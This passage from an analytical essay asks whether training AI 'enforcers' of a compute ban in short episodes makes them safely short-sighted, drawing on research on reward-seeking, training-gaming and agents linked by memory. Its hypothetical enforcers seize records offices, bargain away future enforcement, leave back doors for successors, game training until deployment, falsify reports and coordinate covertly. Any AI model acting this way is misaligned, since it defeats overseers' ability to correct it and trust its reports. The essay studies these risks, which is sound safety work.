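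An enforcer scored on one year's record plus an exact forecast would be a harder case, since it plans only a year ahead but acts like a long-range optimiser. A law based only on how far ahead an agent plans would permit this enforcer and any company's agent trained the same way, while a law based on behaviour would forbid them all if they were capable enough. Regulators would therefore have to examine the forecast in an agent's score as well as the length of its episodes.

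Michael Cohen, who worked on both the boxed agent and the *Science* proposal, still counts myopia among the ways to remove an AI's incentive to seize control of its reward. But in his talk *The loss of control of AI* (2026), he adds that the known solutions seem unavoidably to make a system less capable, so countries would need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom. A lawful enforcer would then probably be weaker than an illegal AI that plans far ahead, so it would have to stop people from building one.

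### Spending the ban's future

An enforcer that gives no weight to next year has no reason to gather power for that year or to keep others from getting it. In the ten-unit example it only neglected upkeep, but it might also give up future enforcement of the ban for a better score now.

Suppose an informant at a chip company secretly gives the enforcer proof of one violation every month, each worth 1 point. The enforcer could prove three violations at once by exposing the informant, but it would then get no more information. With a monthly discount factor of γ, keeping the secret is worth 1/(1 − γ) points, which exceeds 3 only if γ is above 2/3. A less patient enforcer would expose the informant.

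Bargains could do more damage. Suppose a government is about to finish a forbidden run on 30 December, and the overseer scores the enforcer by the calendar year. Stopping the run would lose the enforcer 2 points. It could instead ask the government to wait until 1 January in exchange for the codes that control the power switches at its data centres, which would not lower the current year's score. A far-sighted violator could get almost anything from such an enforcer, as long as the enforcer delivered it after the deadline. This weakens Barak and Edelman's case, because short-sighted AIs may trade away their advantages to far-sighted ones.

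As the horizon shortens, the danger of a sell-off can appear before the danger of a power grab goes away. If the enforcer loses 0.5 points by taking over the records office, it still does so at any γ above 1/3. It exposes its informant at any γ below 2/3, so at γ = 0.5 it does both.

The coalition could rule out some of these trades by requiring the council's signature for any promise that takes effect after the current period and for any public use of a secret source. This would protect the codes and the informant, because the council knows they exist and can judge their value. It would do less to protect the goodwill of governments that let inspectors in, which the enforcer could use up through repeated rough searches that need no signature.

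## Whether episodic training produces short-sighted agents

An enforcer will neglect its sensors or trade away the ban's future enforcement only if it really doesn't care what happens after the period ends. The coalition hopes that training in one-month episodes will produce such an agent, but it can't be sure.

### Why short episodes might work

The simplest kind of reinforcement learning, *policy gradient*, adjusts the model slightly to make the actions that led to a high total reward in an episode more likely. Suppose the episode is June. If the sensors fail in July, the June total is already final, so the failure doesn't affect what the model learns from June. Training therefore never makes the enforcer more likely to take an action in June because it had good results in July.

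Training also discourages long-range aims whenever pursuing them lowers reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them on an impassioned letter urging the world to solve it some time in the next century. The letter may be a better way to get the problem solved eventually, but it scores badly, so training makes such letters rarer. An enforcer that spent half of June designing a detector for 2060 would lose reward in the same way.

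This pressure disappears when the long-range aim doesn't lower the agent's score in training. Suppose one enforcer's goal is to prevent forbidden runs in June and another's is to prevent them forever. In an exercise where the only useful act is to cut the power to a cluster, both cut it and get full marks, so training doesn't favor either. Carlsmith points to evolution as a precedent. It has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected anyone for effects a trillion years ahead, yet some people care about the very distant future.

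### Where an episode really ends

The argument for short episodes also assumes that developers know how long their episodes are. They usually call some natural unit an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith calls this the *intuitive* episode. He contrasts it with the *incentivized* episode, the stretch of time over which training punishes a model for ignoring consequences. The length of the incentivized episode depends on how the training process works, not on what developers call an episode, and they can easily misjudge it.

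Training can directly reward or punish a model only for consequences that occur before training ends. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no change to the model can depend on anything that happens more than six months after an action. For the same reason, no training process could directly punish an enforcer for ignoring what happens in the year 2500.

Below that limit, a developer could still misjudge how long an episode is. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so a developer might call each prediction an episode and conclude that the model never prepares for later words. Carlsmith explains that this would be wrong for the usual design, because training also rewards the model for computation that helps with later tokens.

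Selecting among trained agents can also lengthen an episode. Carlsmith imagines a developer who has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed early games to prepare for the last would have an advantage, even if the ordinary training treated every game separately. A coalition could do this by accident if it ran ten trial enforcers for a year, trained each on its monthly scores, and then deployed the one with the best December. That would favour a candidate that used the spring to prepare, whether by maintaining its sensors or by gaining control of the records office. Carlsmith adds that this kind of selection may exert much weaker pressure than the training itself.

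### A game against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test for this problem. In each round an agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on its choice in the previous round.

| Choice in the previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
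| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round and loses 1 in the next. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 a round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. An agent with a discount factor of zero passes the test if it defects. For the enforcer, cooperating is like updating the chip register, which takes effort this month and helps next month.

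Plain policy-gradient learners passed. They almost never learned to cooperate, which is good evidence for the simple argument in a simple setting.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on its current reward, but the populations often ended up cooperating, especially when they were large and replacements were frequent. One reason is that selection acts over several rounds. Another is that cooperators get copied even when the comparison covers a single round, because a habitual cooperator usually cooperated in the previous round and so earns 0, while a habitual defector earns −1/2.

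Cooperation also appeared without any selection among learners. In *Q-learning*, an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With a discount factor of zero, such agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. If an agent's previous choice were a coin toss, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that mostly repeats its last action usually defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. It can then estimate that cooperating earns about as much as defecting, even though its objective doesn't include the next round.

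Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners among several copies of the environment so that the benefit of each learner's cooperation goes to a different learner. In the simple tests, cooperation fell almost to the level of the plain learners, though it still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. In a simulated news service, a recommender could make its readers easier to predict by changing what they liked. Population-based training made the readers' interests shift faster and further, and swapping did not prevent this.

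A coalition could try swapping by moving its enforcers to a different region every month. If an enforcer took over a region's records office or repaired the sensors there, the benefits would then go to the enforcer that replaced it. Rotation therefore weakens the incentive to do upkeep as well as the incentive to gain power. The overseer's end-of-period value would be the only remaining reason to do repairs.

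These experiments are several years old and used tiny agents. The policy-gradient player in the game had one adjustable number, so it makes little sense to attribute goals to it. The experiments show that a training process can favour behaviour that pays off after the nominal episode, and that a seemingly harmless change to the process can cause this. They don't directly test whether a capable model would come to value the distant future.

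### A short-sighted agent and its copies

A capable agent's reasoning can also lead it to help later episodes. In the button example, pressing gives an agent 1 point and takes 10 from its successor. Even an agent that counts only points from the current episode may refrain, because if it refrains, its predecessor probably did too, sparing it the 10-point loss.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability p that its predecessor made the same choice it is about to make. If it presses, it expects 1 − 10p points. If it refrains, it expects −10(1 − p). Refraining comes out ahead whenever p is above 0.55. When p is 1, pressing goes with a score of −9 and refraining with 0, so a perfectly myopic agent refrains and is 9 points better off. (*Open Problems with Myopia* has "press the button" at this point in the text, evidently a slip, since its own figures favour refraining.)

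The calculation treats the agent's choice as evidence of what its predecessor did. An agent that considers only what its choice *causes* will press, because the predecessor's choice is in the past and pressing adds a point either way. One commenter on the essay argued that policy-gradient training pushes reward-seeking agents towards this causal reasoning, if they encounter such situations in training. The plain learners in the game against one's past self fit that view. It is less clear how an agent would reason about a situation it never encountered in training.

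Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. In another version of the example, pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know what step it is on may be one of those agents, so it doesn't press if it thinks the chance of that is above 10%. An enforcer that can't tell a training exercise from real work might behave well in exercises for much the same reason.

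If the coalition used a fresh copy of one model each month, such reasoning could help the ban. Each copy might update the register because it assumes the previous copy did. But the same reasoning supports any favour that is easy to give and helps the receiver a lot. A copy could leave its successor a back door into the records office, expecting to find one from its predecessor.

### How a long-range aim could arise

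An agent that reasons about its copies still has a short-sighted motive, but training could also produce a goal that extends beyond the episode. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways this could happen. Both involve *training-gaming*, which means deliberately scoring well in training as a means to some other end.

In the more familiar story, the goal arises by itself and the training-gaming comes later. Goals don't ordinarily have end dates. An enforcer would naturally learn to stop forbidden runs, but someone would have to teach it the extra condition that runs after 30 June don't matter. At first the enforcer may not know that it is in training. Once it works this out, it may see that it can stop more runs in the long term if it gets through training unchanged, and then it has a reason to show its trainers whatever they want to see.

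Carlsmith suggests that a model may also measure time in its own units, such as simulated steps or tokens received and produced, rather than in days. Suppose an enforcer learns in simulation that it has 1,000 actions to secure a site. If each action in the real world has to wait a day for an inspector's reply, the same 1,000-action horizon lasts nearly three years. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty about how a model measures time makes goals that outlast the episode more likely.

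A model could also acquire goals without a time limit through reflection. It might begin with a jumble of habits and impulses, later try to work out what it really wants, and settle on such a goal, as some people do after studying ethics. Carlsmith doubts that this comparison is strong evidence about AI. Many people do demanding work without ever reflecting in this way, and many who do reflect still choose near-term goals.

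Developers have a fairly good defence against long-range goals that arise early in training. Before a model understands its situation, they can offer it chances to give up reward now for more of what it wants later, and train it to refuse. For example, they might give the enforcer exercises in which ignoring this month's alarms would prevent more violations next year. The defence weakens once the model knows it is in training, because a model with a long-range goal may then refuse the offer to keep training from changing that goal.

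Carlsmith's other possibility is that training creates the long-range goal *because* that goal leads to training-gaming. Suppose the enforcer has learned to record as many violations as it can each month, including doubtful ones. That isn't quite what the overseer rewards, so training will push the enforcer to change. It could raise its score by learning the right aim. It could also raise its score by starting to want recorded violations for all time, realising that it has to survive training first, and behaving perfectly until training ends.

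Carlsmith finds it hard to see how ordinary training would make the second change, because training makes tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve the score. An enforcer that cares about the next 32 days instead of the next 30 has no more reason to play along if its developers can still modify it on day 33. He compares this to trying to turn a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future by slightly altering the strengths of his brain connections. He doesn't rule it out, because training often finds paths that nobody expected.

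Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because a model trained on them gets used to thinking about distant consequences, though he calls part of this intuition very hazy. He also notes that a month-long episode gives a model no more direct reason to care about distant galaxies than a five-minute one does.

Developers may also create a long-term goal deliberately, by immediately rewarding a model for steps that look likely to produce good results in a year. A model trained this way could learn to please its assessors, or it could come to care about the results themselves. An overseer who adds an end-of-period value to the enforcer's score is training it this way, and so gives up part of the original argument for short episodes.

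Carlsmith adds that judgements about the future are less precise than observed results, which makes it harder to know which long-term goal the training has instilled. One enforcer might want the ban to last, and another might want it to last with itself in charge. If both keep good records and maintain their sensors this year, an overseer who scores them by forecasting the ban's future will probably give them the same score.

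### What the 2026 experiments measured

Researchers have since begun to measure how training affects the motives of large models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined how far the behaviour of OpenAI's model o3 depended on what it believed its *grader*, the process that assigns the reward, would score highly. The study compared versions of o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training.

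If a model were told only what the grader likes, its compliance would not settle this, because it might infer that users like the same thing. So they made two copies of each version and trained them on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies write compact loops. If the first did so 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored the grader and followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

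The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the researchers set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small and changed less. They also checked the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in their scoring. In one model, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points. In another, which Redwood judged to have internalized this behavior less deeply, the gap changed far less.

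Two further tests more closely resemble an enforcer's work. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. In the other, it suffers negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty, while the early version's depended on this much less. An enforcer like the late version would write truthful reports to an overseer it believed was checking for truth, but this offers little reassurance if the overseer has no other source of information.

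This research concerns reward within the episode. An agent that cares only about its present score would do what the grader favors, and so would an agent that wanted to reach deployment unchanged so it could pursue a distant aim there. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to include both. Their results support the view that training can make models care about whatever is scored in training, but don't show how far ahead the models look. An experiment could try to test this by changing what a model believes will happen later if it pleases the grader.

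The trend may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Theory suggests that the variety of the training might matter. A habit such as "check the power records first" earns reward in one kind of exercise, whereas working out what the grader scores highly earns reward in nearly all of them. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win out even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency raises the diversity required by a roughly constant factor.

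Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It likewise predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. An enforcer would need very varied training because it would have to handle everything from customs fraud to new kinds of chip. But this too is a prediction about reward-seeking, and an AI can seek reward in every environment without pursuing anything beyond the end of each episode.

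### Wanting to be selected

A successful model might have learned to want things other than reward. Redwood Research uses the term *fitness-seekers* for AIs that pursue reward or something closely connected with being selected by training. Some want a high reward for the current episode, while others want whatever strengthens their current action. Policy-gradient training strengthens an action in proportion to its *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it, so an agent could in effect care only about the return on its current action. Redwood thinks such an agent might be safer, because taking over the world in one action would be nearly impossible. MONA training favours this motive over wanting reward for the whole episode, though it can produce other motives.

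A *deployment influence-seeker* wants the job whether or not it gets reward, and its horizon is about as long as the process that might select or replace it. That may be weeks for a chatbot that its developer soon replaces, but for an enforcer in a permanent post it is as long as the ban lasts, because the enforcer could be replaced at any time. The same model therefore has a longer horizon as an enforcer than as a chatbot. A fixed term would shorten the enforcer's horizon if the enforcer believed that the term was really fixed.

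Developers can look for these motives with what Redwood calls an *honest test*, in which they make the AI a real offer of full control over its own training on an isolated computer. An agent that cares only about reward in this episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows its developers will then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker or a schemer should decline. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and it has little reason to believe it.

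If developers then keep retraining until no model takes the offer, they may get a trustworthy model, but they may instead get an influence-seeker or a reward-seeker that has learned to distrust such offers. This retraining can lengthen models' time horizons while the test results improve, just as the audits removed short-term tamperers and left the patient ones.

Redwood also doubts that short-sighted motives would last through a long deployment. If an AI has mostly short-term aims and a slight interest in the long term, the long-term interest is more likely to win out when the AI reflects, because an aim that ends tonight gives it no reason to preserve that aim. An influence-seeking AI that has already secured its position may have little left to gain in the near future, so even a faint concern about later influence could start to guide its actions. Redwood presents these arguments as speculative.

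Even an AI that wants only reward for its present actions might look far ahead if someone could assign that reward later. Redwood's February 2026 essay *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* discusses this problem. A government that wanted the enforcer to overlook a forbidden run in June could promise to go back to the June records and reward that decision generously once it controls the enforcer's training. The reward for the June decision would then depend on who holds power in December or ten years later. Redwood is unsure how much to worry about such offers, partly because an AI may be too short-sighted to care about reward that arrives so late.

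Redwood Research suggests that developers of AIs that monitor other AIs might avoid keeping the records needed to train on a particular decision afterwards. A coalition would find that difficult because it needs a full account of what its enforcer did and why, both to audit the enforcer and to convince suspicious governments that the inspections are fair.

### Episodes joined by credit and memory

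Many of these arguments assume that one episode ends before another begins, but this is less and less true of AI agents. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*, and long tasks exceed this limit. Developers therefore let agents clear the context and continue from notes.

*Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind called CORAL. The agent saves notes on its progress and the facts it has confirmed, then starts what the paper calls a new episode with only the instructions, the question and those notes. During reinforcement learning, the training process scores the answer in the final episode and gives every earlier episode the same reward. If an agent takes four episodes to answer a question correctly, the first episode, including the notes written in it, is rewarded for the answer given in the fourth.

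Carlsmith's distinction applies here. The intuitive episode is the stretch between two resets, and the incentivized episode is the whole task. Redwood defines an episode as all the actions that share a reward, so its definition also makes the whole task one episode. If the coalition trained an enforcer this way, with a reset every month and one score for the year, it would be rewarding a year of foresight, even if it called each month an episode.

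The shared credit made only a modest difference to CORAL's performance. On GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps of research, a small model scored 41.6% after learning to imitate good examples and 42.8% after the reinforcement learning. The shared credit still gives the agent an incentive to prepare for later episodes, and it does so deliberately, because an agent that doesn't prepare for them is bad at long tasks. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether their agent cared about anything that happened after the task ended.

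Memory can connect episodes even without training. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov et al., 2026) describes an agent that worked for ten days to reproduce a published research result, with a person checking in once a day. Its context was reset 47 times, and each time it used files to resume its work. The model did not change, but its early notes altered its later behavior. For example, when one of its assistants stopped watching a job that was still running, the agent added a rule against this to all later instructions. When the mistake happened again, the rule became part of the software, and the problem did not recur.

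That is what a coalition would want from an enforcer tracing chips that go missing over eight years. It also means that an aim could survive in the files even if no session had a horizon longer than a few hours. Redwood Research worries that if even one session began to pursue an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance, it could pass the goal on through persistent memory, shared context or continued training.

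Agents can also find links that nobody provided. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident at OpenAI in which agents in separate, supposedly isolated environments coordinated through a shared message board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the board handed its work to a successor as its computing budget ran down.

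An agent that cared only about its own run would seem to have little reason to do that. Still, the handover doesn't prove that the agent had a goal about the distant future. It may have wanted the task finished no matter which agent finished it, like Carlsmith's model that goes on caring about a maths problem after its five minutes are up. The practical effect is much the same for an overseer who had counted on separate runs to keep horizons short.

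The coalition could restrict what passes from one month's enforcer to the next. It might allow entries for sites, dates and chip counts, and forbid free text, where it would be easier to hide an aim or a favour for a successor. The eight-year diversion would still show up in the counts. But an enforcer that suspected a customs office of starting to answer questions too quickly could not record that suspicion, and the next month's enforcer would have to notice the change for itself.
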